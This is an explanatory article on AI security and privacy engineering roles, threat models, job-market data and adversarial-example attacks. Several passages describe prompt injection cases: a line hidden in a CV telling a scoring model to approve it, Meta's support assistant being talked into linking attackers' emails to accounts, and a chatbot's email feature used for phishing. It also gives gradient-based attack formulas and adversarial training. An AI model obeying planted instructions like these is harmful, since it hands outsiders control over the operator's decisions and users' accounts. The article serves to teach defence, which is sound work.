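# AI security engineers and privacy engineers: how they protect models from attack and data leakage, and how organisations divide the work

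## What do AI security and privacy engineers protect, and from whom?

AI security engineers protect AI models, and the software built around them, from people who try to manipulate, corrupt or steal them. Privacy engineers turn privacy law and policy into technical design and check that systems do not expose personal data. The two groups often work on the same system, because a model that serves the public attracts attackers and also takes in a lot of information about its users.

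### A customer-service assistant and its parts

Suppose an online retailer puts a chat assistant on its website. Customers ask it where a parcel is, how to return a pair of shoes, or how to get back into a locked account. The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists first contact with customers among everyday business uses of AI, along with taking restaurant orders and setting insurance premiums (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025).

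The assistant is built around a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). An outside developer probably trained it, first on a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet, and then on smaller sets of example answers and human judgements, which push it towards helpful replies and away from harmful ones. Training produces the weights, the numbers that determine what the model outputs for a given input. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Some developers publish them, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access to the model. The retailer may then train the model a little further on its records of past support conversations.

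Inference means running a trained model. When a customer types a question, the retailer's software gives the model one long text to continue, containing a system prompt (the retailer's standing instructions, such as a rule about refunds), the conversation so far and the new question. Many assistants also use retrieval, in which the software searches help pages and order records for relevant passages and adds them to the text. The assistant may also have tools. If the model outputs a request to look up an order or send a password-reset link, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A model that acts through tools like this is an agent. The retailer also logs customers' messages, the model's answers and which tools ran.

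The training data may include old complaints with names and addresses in them, and anyone who can slip text into that data may be able to change how the finished model behaves. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without paying for access and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. During inference, the main concern is that the assistant behaves correctly, for example by quoting the real refund policy and showing customers only their own orders. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) adds other things to protect, including system prompts, passwords and other credentials, and the details that a model passes to its tools. It also covers running costs, since an attacker can flood a service with expensive requests that the operator has to pay for.

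Tools put customers' accounts and the company's reputation within an attacker's reach. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) describes how a security researcher used a harmless-looking feature, which emailed customers a transcript of their chat, to send phishing messages from the company's own address. Logs also need protection, but are easier to forget. *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the news site Cybernews found a storage area belonging to the AI service 302.ai that had exposed 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information. An attacker could have obtained those logs without tricking a model, though Cybernews did not confirm any malicious access.

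### Threat models

Nobody can defend all of this against everyone, so engineers narrow the job by writing a threat model. It describes what they are protecting, who might attack it, what the attacker can see and do, and what the attacker wants. The common vocabulary for this comes from NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, the type of system, and the stage of its life cycle.

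An attacker may want to disable the service, make it produce output of their choosing, obtain restricted information, or get around the owner's limits on its use.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its training data, its internal design and, for a language model, its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can send queries and read the answers but knows little or nothing else. Gray-box attacks fall between, for example when the attacker knows the model's design but not its weights. Engineers test against white-box attacks because a defence that survives the best-informed attacker should survive the rest. Vassilev and colleagues concede that the white-box assumptions are very strong, but they are more realistic than they used to be. If the retailer builds on a model with published weights,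 an attacker can download the same weights and practise on them.

Access is a separate matter from knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues list four kinds for generative systems, meaning those that produce text, images and the like:

- Query access lets the attacker send messages to the model, as any customer can.
- Resource control lets the attacker change something that the system will read, such as a web page or a document.
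- Training data control lets the attacker add or alter some of the examples from which the model learns.
- Model control lets the attacker change the weights, either because the developer published them or because it sells a service for customising them.

Someone who plants a sentence in a product review has resource control, which may be enough to attack a model that reads the review, even if that person knows nothing about the model and never opens the chat window.

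*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes outsiders, who can only leave content where an agent may find it, from users with legitimate but limited access and from supply-chain attackers, who can tamper with the models, tools or software that the company buys. It also distinguishes a single attempt from a campaign over many sessions, in which an attacker can learn from failures.

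For the retailer, one threat model might describe a customer with a free account who can send any number of messages, sees only the replies, and wants another customer's address. *LeakSealer* (2025), which proposes a defence against prompt injection and data leaks, uses a threat model of similar scope. Its attacker wants forbidden content or confidential information but can only send queries. The attacker cannot see past conversations or alter the training data, and does not know whether the model retrieves documents or whether those documents contain personal data. This is a reasonable description of a stranger using a chat window, but it leaves out the supplier who ships a doctored model and the outsider who can edit a help page. Evidence that a defence stops the stranger is therefore little evidence that it would stop either of the other two.

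### The NIST map of attacks

The field that studies these attacks goes by the name of adversarial machine learning. Four headings cover most of what Vassilev and colleagues describe:

- Evasion: the attacker alters an input so that a working model gets it wrong, for instance labelling a doctored stop sign as a speed limit sign.
- Poisoning: the attacker tampers with the training data, or with the model itself, to change how the finished model behaves.
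- Privacy attacks: the attacker extracts restricted information about the training data, the model, or the material that the system can read.
- Misuse: the attacker gets round the owner's restrictions to obtain output that the owner meant to block.

These categories overlap somewhat. Evasion and poisoning are methods, while privacy and misuse describe an attacker's goals, and one method can serve several goals. The NIST index, for example, lists prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, under availability, integrity and privacy. Researchers also disagree about how to divide the categories. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to working systems, puts misuse under integrity instead of in its own category.

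The NIST taxonomy's use of "privacy" is likely to mislead newcomers. It classifies theft of a model's weights or design as a privacy compromise, while most security specialists would call it a loss of confidentiality. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge the difference and follow their field's usage. But stealing a model harms the company that trained it and need not reveal anything about a living person.

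### Where ordinary software security falls short

Much of the work is ordinary security. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) examines a healthcare assistant built on a language model and sorts the threats to it into three families: conventional ones such as stolen passwords and intercepted traffic, technical attacks on the model, and manipulation through conversation. Long-established practice covers the conventional threats, but the other two families are harder to defend against, partly because of how models acquire their behaviour.

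A language model's behaviour comes from training, and no line of code states when it will refuse a request. Engineers therefore can't correct a failure by finding the faulty line, as they could in a conventional program. Megas and colleagues describe AI vulnerabilities as more dependent on context and harder to predict, find and diagnose than those of other computer systems, and they note that some are inherent in the model or its training data. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that exist in parts of cryptography. Engineers mostly adopt defences because they seem to work, and a new attack can defeat them.

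Instructions and data also reach a language model through the same channel. Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection attack, the attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers learned to send the command and the customer's entry separately, so that the database never treats the entry as a command. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no such separation to enforce, because inside the model there is only ever a "next token". In the article's example, a recruitment system uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may follow that instruction. David C thinks engineers may never fully fix this weakness and should limit the damage an attack can do.

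Engineers also protect the training data. A company can restrict access to a database or delete a customer's record from it, but if a model has already trained on that record, its weights may still carry traces of it. Vassilev and colleagues explain that cryptographic methods can keep the data secret during training, but people who later query the finished model may still extract information about the data.

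### Security and privacy

Security means stopping an adversary, while privacy means handling personal data properly, which an organisation can fail to do even without an adversary. In a draft of version 1.1 of its Privacy Framework, NIST (2025) gives the example of smart electricity meters that recorded household consumption in such detail that the data could reveal what people did inside their homes. Some communities objected even though the meters were "operating as intended". NIST treats good security as necessary but not sufficient for privacy. Security and privacy overlap when a breach, such as theft by an outsider or snooping by an employee, harms the people whose data it exposes.

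The retailer's assistant could have a security failure without a privacy failure. Brejlová's *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery* ("Your company chatbot may be working for hackers") reports that a specialist demonstrated in Prague that outsiders can use simple customer chatbots instead of AI services they would otherwise pay for. If a stranger gets the retailer's assistant to write computer code all night, the retailer pays for the computing, but no customer data leaks.

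Suppose the retailer trains its model on years of support conversations without asking the customers. NIST's draft framework lists training on data collected without people's consent as a source of privacy risk. A security audit could still find nothing wrong, because nobody has broken in and the assistant works perfectly. NIST also warns that processing data can cause people problems even when an organisation complies fully with the law.

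A 2026 breach at Meta involved both kinds of failure. Attackers asked Meta's AI support assistant to link their own email addresses to other people's Instagram accounts, then reset the passwords and took over the accounts. Gizmodo, citing Meta's filing with the attorney general of Maine, reports that the breach began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May. Meta counted 20,225 people as potentially affected but, according to SecurityWeek, cautioned that the true number may be smaller because some of the password resets may have come from the real owners. The attackers could log in only to accounts without two-factor authentication. In those accounts, they could access dates of birth, contact details and direct messages, according to This Week in Security.

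The cause is debatable. Meta said that the support tool "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in separate code, which failed to check that the email address matched the account. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) thought that the attack hardly qualified as prompt injection and that nobody should have given a support bot the power to hand over accounts in one step. They can both be right, since the missing check was an ordinary programming error that engineers knew how to prevent long before language models, and connecting account recovery to a chat window let an attacker exploit the error just by asking.

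### Securing AI and using AI for security

People also use "AI security" to mean using AI to defend other computer systems. Megas and colleagues distinguish three activities. "Secure" means protecting AI systems, their data and their supply chains, which includes protecting the retailer's assistant. "Defend" means using AI in defensive work, for example to find the few security alerts that matter among many. "Thwart" means preparing for attackers who use AI, perhaps to write more convincing fraudulent emails.

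Official descriptions do not always divide the work in the same way. The NICE Framework, a US catalogue of cybersecurity skills that the government agency CISA publishes online, has an AI security entry that includes protecting AI from cyberattack, containing it where people use it, and countering malicious uses of it. This covers most of Secure and some of Thwart. The activities also overlap in practice. If the retailer buys an AI tool to sift its security alerts, an attacker who can fool that tool can hide a break-in, so the tool needs its own threat model.

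## What do the two kinds of engineer do, and what must they know?

Job advertisements give a fairly detailed picture of both jobs, but they describe the person an employer hopes to hire, and the actual work may differ. The most informative advertisements come from a few rich AI developers. Interviews and surveys give a better idea of the work at other organisations.

### Security engineers

OpenAI's job advertisement *Security Engineer, Agent Security* describes a role protecting the company's most important assets, including user and customer data, from the risks that agents introduce. Much of the job is limiting what an agent can access and do, whatever the model outputs.

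OpenAI wants the engineer to build several kinds of control. Sandboxing runs an agent's code in an isolated environment, with its own files and processes, so that a harmful command does little damage outside it. Identity controls give the agent its own credentials and attach permissions to them. The retailer's assistant, for example, might have an account that can read the current customer's orders but nobody else's. Network controls restrict which computers the agent can contact, which makes it harder for an attacker who has manipulated the agent to get data out. The engineer also writes code for monitoring pipelines, which collect records of what agents do over a very large number of runs and check them for signs of trouble.

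Candidates need to program well in Python or a systems language such as Go or Rust, and to have run secure services that rarely fail. OpenAI also asks for deep knowledge of isolation techniques, hands-on network security and experience with at least one big cloud provider. Familiarity with AI security comes last on the list, marked "nice-to-have but valuable", even though the job title includes the word "agent". This fits the work, which is to limit the damage when a model follows a malicious instruction. Programmers were isolating untrusted software long before language models existed. The engineer still needs some understanding of how a model can go wrong in order to write threat models for agents. Base pay runs from $266,000 to $445,000.

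OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security* role has the same pay range and is even closer to conventional security. The team protects the data centres, computing clusters and storage that hold model weights and user data against both insiders and outside attackers. Its projects include encrypting checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), isolating networks, and managing the keys and passwords that machines use to identify themselves to one another. OpenAI lists no AI expertise among the qualities it wants for this role.

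Other employers ask for AI knowledge more often. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) presents research by the AI Workforce Consortium, a group that Cisco founded with other large technology and recruitment companies, on a year of cybersecurity job postings in the G7 economies that involved AI agents. Even among these postings, fewer than half (42%) asked for knowledge of how to secure AI models, and 27% asked for AI red-teaming, which means attacking AI systems with the owner's permission to find their weaknesses. More asked for Python (55%) and for skill in writing prompts and giving a model the context it needs (46%).

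### Privacy engineers at AI developers

AI developers expect their privacy engineers to know far more about machine learning. OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Privacy* role involves attacking the company's own models to see what information they leak. One test is membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Another is model inversion, which uses a model's outputs to reconstruct features of its training data. The engineer also looks for memorisation, where a model has stored training passages closely enough to reproduce them.

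The same person designs training methods that leak less data. These include differential privacy, which puts a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the result, and federated learning, in which a model learns from data that stays on people's own devices or with separate organisations. Such methods can make a model less accurate or more expensive to train, so OpenAI wants someone to study the trade-off and publish what they learn. The engineer also writes privacy standards and audit procedures covering everything from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, and works with lawyers and policy staff to turn new regulations into technical safeguards.

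Anthropic's *Privacy Research Engineer, Safeguards* role has a similar mixture of duties and pays $320,000 to $485,000. The engineer audits how Anthropic uses data in its most advanced models, develops training algorithms that protect privacy, and works out how to measure whether they succeed. Anthropic also wants the engineer to represent users' interests inside the company. Candidates need strong Python, a deep understanding of how language models train, and experience with the main privacy techniques. Published research helps but is not required.

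For example, Anthropic expects candidates to know how differential privacy differs from k-anonymity, l-diversity and t-closeness, which are conditions for anonymising a table of records. In a k-anonymous table, every person shares the same identifying details, such as age band and postcode, with at least k − 1 others. This doesn't protect people if everyone in such a group has the same illness, because anyone who can place a neighbour in the group then learns the neighbour's illness. L-diversity therefore requires a variety of sensitive values within each group, and t-closeness requires each group's mix of values to resemble the mix in the whole table. All three are properties of the table being released, while differential privacy is a property of the computation that produces the output.

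Apple's *Senior Privacy Engineer* job, from an older advertisement for work on generative AI, involves more reviewing. The engineer examines planned features for privacy problems, audits new products for bugs, and looks at the customer data that engineering teams collect. Apple warns candidates that they will work on several unrelated systems each week. It also asks for experience with differential privacy or private federated learning, and the engineer helps plan how Apple will use both.

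OpenAI lists the job under Security, Anthropic under Safeguards (its trust and safety group), and Apple under Software and Services. A category on a careers page is only weak evidence of who reports to whom. OpenAI's choice makes sense for this particular job, since writing threat models and attacking the company's own models is very similar to security work.

### Privacy engineers elsewhere

Most privacy engineers probably spend less time on research than these advertisements suggest. For *Defining Privacy Engineering as a Profession* (2025), Samarin, Narla and colleagues interviewed 27 people who worked in privacy engineering in the United States, for about an hour each, between late 2023 and late 2024. The researchers wanted to learn what practitioners mean by "privacy engineer", so they let people decide for themselves whether they were one. They recruited through LinkedIn and asked participants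 to suggest others. No new themes appeared after the first 12 interviews.

The sample is heavily skewed towards big technology companies. 93% of participants worked in technology and software, half worked for organisations with at least 100,000 people, and 56% lived in California. They averaged seven and a half years' experience in privacy. Samarin and colleagues warn that their method attracts well-connected and motivated people, and they caution against reading the results as statistics about the whole profession. A privacy engineer in a hospital or a small European company may have quite a different job.

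Even within this group, most participants said the role has no agreed definition. Some wrote code and designed systems, while others mainly explained policy to colleagues, who sometimes mistook them for security engineers. Nearly all still agreed that the work is technical. As one put it, "it's an engineer for a reason". They had to follow data through a complicated system and understand its design well enough to suggest a change that the product team could make.

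Privacy reviews took up much of their time. The engineer reads a design document or a proposal for a new feature, works out what could go wrong for the people whose data it uses, and recommends changes. One participant described going back to verify that the team had made them. If the retailer wanted to train its assistant on old support conversations, a reviewer might ask whether customers had agreed to this, whether the model needed their names and addresses, and how long the company would keep the logs. If the team promised to remove the addresses, the reviewer would check a sample of the processed data for any that remained.

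Many of the questions in a review come from the law. Participants felt responsible for turning broad rules, such as those in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, into requirements programmers could implement. For example, a company that should collect no more data than it needs still has to work out which columns to delete from a database. They described long negotiations with legal teams, and sometimes trial and error. Laws also differ by place, industry and company size, and they keep changing. Almost half of the participants held an International Association of Privacy Professionals certification for privacy technologists, but none specifically mentioned any other legal training.

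Their employers had trouble judging how well they did all this. With few exceptions, participants said they were evaluated informally, based on conversations with managers, the opinions of colleagues, or the absence of privacy incidents. The absence of incidents is a poor measure because it may be the result of good reviews or of luck, and an engineer who talks a team out of collecting sensitive data can't show that this prevented an incident. Samarin and colleagues recommend more formal measures, such as how often product plans include privacy controls. They also suggest counting the incidents that engineers avoided, which would be hard to do.

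The engineers also sometimes worked against their employers' short-term interests. Product teams wanted to release features quickly and collect more data, and some participants said privacy got attention only after an incident or a regulator's inquiry. One believed companies take security more seriously because the consequences are harsher, and said a chief security officer can end up in prison. Several participants had more success when they took their concerns directly to executives, who then changed policies or provided more resources.

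A privacy engineer's department affected how much support and authority they had. Engineers in legal departments could cite regulatory requirements but struggled when they proposed technical changes. Those in engineering departments could influence a design more easily but found it harder to get the lawyers' approval. Others worked in security or product teams. Samarin and colleagues describe the work as centred on data governance, legal compliance and design, so a privacy engineer in a security team may have different priorities from their colleagues.

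These interviews probably differ from the research advertisements because they come from a different kind of employer. A company that trains large models can change how it trains them, so it can use someone who reduces data leakage from training. The retailer buys a finished model and can't change how it was trained. Unless it trains the model further on its own records, its privacy engineer has more influence over what the assistant can look up and what the company logs. Model developers need reviewers too, as the legal and auditing duties in OpenAI's advertisement suggest, but the retailer would have little use for a researcher who invents training algorithms.

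### Neighbouring titles

The SANS Institute (2026), which sells security training, screened 10,643 job postings in September for a guide to careers in AI security. The guide covers ten roles, and employers already advertise four of them under their own titles: AI/ML security engineer, AI red team engineer, AI security architect, and AI governance and security risk lead.

An AI red team engineer attacks the company's AI systems and reports what worked. The role differs from a security engineer's mostly in emphasis, since the red team looks for vulnerabilities and the security engineer has to fix them and keep the service running. An AI security architect works earlier, deciding how the parts of a system will fit together, which tools a model gets and where the software will check the model's actions. A governance lead tracks which AI systems the organisation uses, assesses their risks and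 writes the rules for approving them, although someone else may have the power to stop a launch.

People in several roles could have helped prevent the breach of Meta's support assistant. An architect might have refused to connect account recovery to a chat window. A red team engineer could have found the flaw by asking the assistant to link a stranger's email address to an account. The security engineer would have added the missing check, and a governance lead might have insisted on a test before the launch. In a small company, one person may do all these jobs.

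### Are these new jobs?

Five of the ten roles in the SANS guide are existing security jobs that have acquired AI duties. They include incident responders, penetration testers (who break into systems with permission) and analysts in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches a company's alerts. The tenth role is work that employers want done but have not given a title.

The separate jobs exist in modest numbers. *AI security hiring focuses on red-teaming, SOC orchestration and governance* (Geller, 2026) reports that businesses on SANS's tracker were seeking hundreds of AI security specialists. Some of these openings are for managing AI tools inside a SOC rather than protecting models.

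SANS has a commercial interest in its guide's conclusions, because the guide matches every role to a SANS course and a certification from GIAC, SANS's certification body. SANS benefits particularly from the conclusion that ordinary security jobs are turning into AI jobs, which makes every working analyst a possible customer. But it took the employers it names from public careers sites and read their postings individually, so anyone who doubts the job titles can look for them.

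NIST, which doesn't sell courses, also treats AI security as something that people in many jobs need to know. Its NICE Framework describes cybersecurity work mainly through work roles and competency areas. A work role is a set of tasks and the knowledge and skills they require. CISA's *NICE Framework Competency Areas* defines a competency area as a cluster of knowledge and skill statements that correlate with a person's ability to perform tasks in a particular field, but the area itself doesn't include tasks. The wider framework's statements include "Knowledge of privacy laws and regulations" and "Skill in evaluating supplier trustworthiness".

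NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0*, released in December 2025, lists AI security as a competency area with 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements. NIST wrote 31 of the knowledge statements and seven of the skill statements for this release, and took the other 52, more than half of the total, from its existing catalogue. By this rough count, much of what someone needs to learn about AI security is security knowledge that NIST had already written down for other purposes.

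NIST also made the description much broader. The previous version, which CISA has published online, concentrated on threats to and from AI. The new one describes a learner's capability to understand AI systems and use them securely, while maximising benefit and minimising risk. An office manager who chooses a safe AI tool for the company would partly fit the new description, but an engineer who builds sandboxes for agents needs technical depth that it does not mention.

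NIST chose a competency area because the knowledge is useful in many jobs. *Incorporating AI Tasks, Knowledge, and Skills in the NICE Framework* (Prebil, 2024) gives systems testing, research and development, and privacy compliance as examples of work roles it could apply to. A tester and a privacy compliance officer may both need to know that a model can reveal its training data. The tester will try to make the model reveal it, and the compliance officer will ask whether the company may use the data at all. Prebil also says that competency areas focus on the learner and work roles focus on the work.

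In NIST's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce*, Karen Wetzel, who leads the development of the NICE Framework, calls the content of the competency area "broad" and "basic". She explains that NIST will add AI tasks separately, to existing work roles and perhaps to new ones. NIST does create specialist roles when it sees a need. Its *Change Logs* record a new role in March 2025 for engineers who secure operational technology, such as the computers that control industrial machinery. *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0*, released in April 2026, added one for managing security risks in supply chains. Neither release created a work role for AI security.

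### AI skills in job postings

The AI Workforce Consortium found that an average of 28.5% of G7 cybersecurity postings asked for AI skills between October 2025 and March 2026, up from 14.2% in the same months a year earlier. Total postings grew by 9.5% over the same period, which implies that postings asking for AI skills more than doubled in number while those without them fell by roughly 9%. This fits SANS's description of existing jobs gaining new duties better than it fits the emergence of a separate profession.

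But an "AI skill" in these figures may have nothing to do with protecting AI. The Consortium searched postings for keywords, so an analyst who uses an AI tool to sort alerts would count the same as an engineer who secures a model. Its profile of the changing SOC analyst includes recognising prompt injection, but most of the new skills involve supervising AI tools and checking their output. Much of the growth may therefore fall under what NIST's draft profile calls Defend rather than Secure. The Consortium's members also include companies that sell AI products. *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double* (Coker, 2026) names Google, IBM, Microsoft and SAP among the founders.

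US cybersecurity postings that require AI skills also advertised higher pay, with a median salary 14.9% above the median for all cybersecurity postings. Some of that gap may exist because employers ask for AI skills in more senior jobs, which would pay well anyway.

Postings for security engineers and security analysts have declined steadily for three years, and those for cloud security engineers have fallen 43% since 2022, according to figures from the US recruitment firm CyberSN reported by SC Media. CyberSN attributes the decline to AI automation and to companies outsourcing security, though a count of postings can't establish the cause. The figures cover particular job titles, not all US security hiring. They are compatible with the Consortium's growth figures, because a market can grow for a year and still be smaller than it was in 2022.

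### Routes into the work

The most obvious route into AI security engineering is ordinary security or infrastructure engineering. Someone who already knows cloud systems, networks and isolation could meet most of OpenAI's requirements for its agent security job and learn about attacks on models afterwards. A machine learning specialist who has never run a secure service would have more to learn. Red-teaming draws on a different background, and SANS offers a course for penetration testers who want to attack AI systems.

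Privacy engineers have at least two routes, research and review. Research jobs require machine learning, mathematics and enough engineering skill to turn a new paper into reliable code. Review jobs require software engineering, a working knowledge of privacy law, and patience with colleagues whose priority is releasing the product. One participant in Samarin and colleagues' study described much of the job as "influencing". Many of the engineers in the study enjoyed teaching others about privacy, and several had entered the field because they considered privacy a human right.

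Beginners face a harder market. The Consortium found that postings with a senior title grew by 65% in the year to the winter of 2025–26, while those with a junior title grew by 5.9%. But only 6.7% of postings had a senior title and 0.7% a junior one, so these figures leave out most of the market. In May 2026, Cisco asked 8,000 security leaders what they find hardest to get from entry-level candidates. Hands-on experience with AI agents came first at 49%, just ahead of technical depth at 48% and people skills at 45%.

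AI is taking over some of the work that beginners used to learn from. The SANS Institute's *2026 Cybersecurity Workforce Research Report*, based on 947 respondents, most of them security leaders, found that AI had changed the size or structure of 74% of teams, though only 16% reported staff cuts. When SANS asked which roles AI was reducing, the most common answer was SOC and security analysts, at 32%. Only 24% of organisations had clear and well-communicated career paths. The survey also found that 64% use certifications to check people's skills, but SANS and GIAC, which published the survey, sell certifications and have a commercial interest in that finding.

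The Consortium suggests that companies have junior staff do some basic tasks by hand and then check the work of AI tools, since they must be able to read network traffic to judge a tool's analysis of it. It also cites apprenticeships, such as a paid 12-month programme in Washington, DC, that combines 15 weeks of technical training with nine months of work at the consultancy Accenture, a Consortium member. The Consortium has not evaluated the programme.

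## How can small changes to an input fool a model, and can models be made to resist them?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Researchers have mostly studied them in images. Suppose the retailer asks customers to photograph goods that arrive broken, and gives a refund if an image classifier (a model that sorts pictures into categories) detects damage. A dishonest customer could adjust the colours in a photo of an intact vase, by amounts too small to see, until the classifier labels it as damaged. Researchers have known about this problem for more than a decade but have only partly solved it.

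### A linear classifier

The simplest classifier multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. In a photo, the features are the brightness values of the pixels. Making a pixel brighter raises the damage score if its weight is positive and lowers the score if its weight is negative.

Suppose the attacker knows the weights and may change each feature by at most a small amount, ε (epsilon). The best plan is to raise every feature that has a positive weight by ε and lower every feature that has a negative weight by ε. All the changes then push the score the same way, and it rises by

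ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With 1,000 features, an average absolute weight of 0.1 and an ε of 0.01, the absolute weights add up to 100 and the score rises by 1.0. If the intact vase scored 0.6 below the threshold, it now scores 0.4 above it, although no pixel has changed by more than 1% of the range from black to white.

Random changes of the same size would have little effect, because they mostly cancel out. If every weight had a size of 0.1 and the attacker tossed a coin to decide whether to raise or lower each pixel, the score would typically move by about 0.03. A classifier can therefore cope well with grainy photos and still be fooled by someone who knows its weights.

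Larger inputs make the attack easier. A colour photo 224 pixels square contains 150,528 values, so with the same average weight and the same ε, the score would move by about 150. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed this explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and tried the attack on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The attack raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They used a much larger ε, a quarter of the brightness range, but people can still read the digits easily.

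### Attacks on neural networks

A neural network has no single weight for each pixel, but an attacker can use gradients instead. Training relies on a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is, and on gradients, which give the direction and rate at which the loss changes when something else changes. A developer computes the gradient for the weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss. An attacker computes the gradient for the input, without changing the weights, to find out whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the loss.

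The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

This is exactly the attack above for a linear classifier, but only an approximation for a neural network, because the network's gradient changes as the input changes. Goodfellow and colleagues still used it to make one network misclassify 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

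Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger version in which the attacker takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Whenever a pixel drifts more than ε from its original value, the attacker moves it back to the limit, which is the "projection". In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different altered images but with very similar losses. The researchers took this as evidence that PGD comes close to the worst that any gradient-based attack could do, though they could not rule out a few rare and much worse cases.

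Researchers still disagree about why neural networks are so vulnerable to small input changes. Goodfellow and colleagues thought networks behave too much like linear classifiers. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that a network's behaviour is less linear along the direction of an attack than along a random direction, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

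*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a geometric explanation. It uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photos in ten classes, where each photo consists of 3,072 numbers. The images that an ordinary network confidently puts in one class vary along about 3,060 dimensions, while real photos of that class vary along only about 10. Almost any image is therefore close to one that the network would confidently classify as a cat. Across 18 networks, those whose confidently classified images varied along fewer dimensions resisted attacks better. This correlation doesn't establish that reducing the number of dimensions would make a network robust.

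### Attackers who cannot see the weights

The dishonest customer probably can't compute a gradient, because the retailer keeps the classifier on its own servers. One alternative is to change the photo a little, submit it, and keep the changes that raise the score. This takes many queries, and more if the retailer returns a decision without a score.

An attacker who doesn't have a model's weights can also attack a different model and hope that the result transfers. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the same altered images often fool models with different designs and training data. An attacker can therefore download or train a substitute, run PGD on it in private, and submit only the finished photo. Mądry and colleagues tested how much weaker transferred attacks are against a network they had trained to resist attack. The network classified 50.0% of images correctly when they attacked it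 directly, 64.2% when they prepared the attack on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when they prepared it on an undefended version. Keeping the weights secret therefore helps, but an attacker with a good substitute can still cause many errors.

Physical objects are harder to attack. Someone who doctors a stop sign can't set individual pixels, and the camera will capture the sign from different distances and angles and in different light. The attacker can simulate many of these views, average the gradient over them, and look for a pattern that works in most, a technique called expectation over transformation. The refund cheat doesn't need it, because the retailer accepts an uploaded file.

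### Adversarial training

The most successful practical defence is to train the model on adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues express this as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: the average of [ maximise over δ: L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for a training image, y for its correct label, L for the loss, and δ for a change of at most ε to each pixel. The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the most harmful change to each image. The outer part is the developer's problem of finding weights that keep the loss low even after that change. Nobody can solve either part exactly for a large network, so training alternates between approximate solutions:

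1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. For each image, start from a random point within the limit and run PGD to find a change that raises the loss.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels.
4. Take the next batch and attack the updated model.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps and let each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Each update needed seven gradient computations for the attack and one for the weights, so training took roughly eight times as much computing as usual. The networks also had to be large, because small ones assigned every image to the same class. Training with the one-step attack didn't work with this limit, because networks learned to handle only the narrow range of changes it produces and stayed defenceless against PGD.

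Adversarial training also lowered the network's accuracy on unaltered images, from 95.2% with normal training to 87.3%. Under the strongest attack, the adversarially trained network classified 45.8% of images correctly. For the retailer, that would mean misjudging many more honest customers' photos every day to resist cheats who may be rare. Adversarial training can also make a model leak more about its training data.

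### How robust are the best models?

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, records robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. It uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks. These are some of its results for CIFAR-10, as the leaderboard stood in April 2026, with the same limit of 8 out of 255:

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
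|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 94.78% | 0% |
| Network from Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Top-ranked network | 93.68% | 73.71% |

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) produced the top-ranked network by adding 300 million synthetic images to its training data. The network gets about 6% of the test images wrong without an attack and more than a quarter wrong under attack. Results are much worse on CIFAR-100, which has similar photos in 100 classes. According to RobustBench, the leading model there has 75.22% ordinary accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy.

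Robustness reduces ordinary accuracy by more than the roughly one percentage point the table suggests. Bunzel (2026) argues in *VanillaBench* that researchers rarely compare robust models with good undefended ones. The best undefended model for CIFAR-10 reaches 99.5% accuracy, and the top-ranked robust network makes more than twelve times as many mistakes on unaltered photos.

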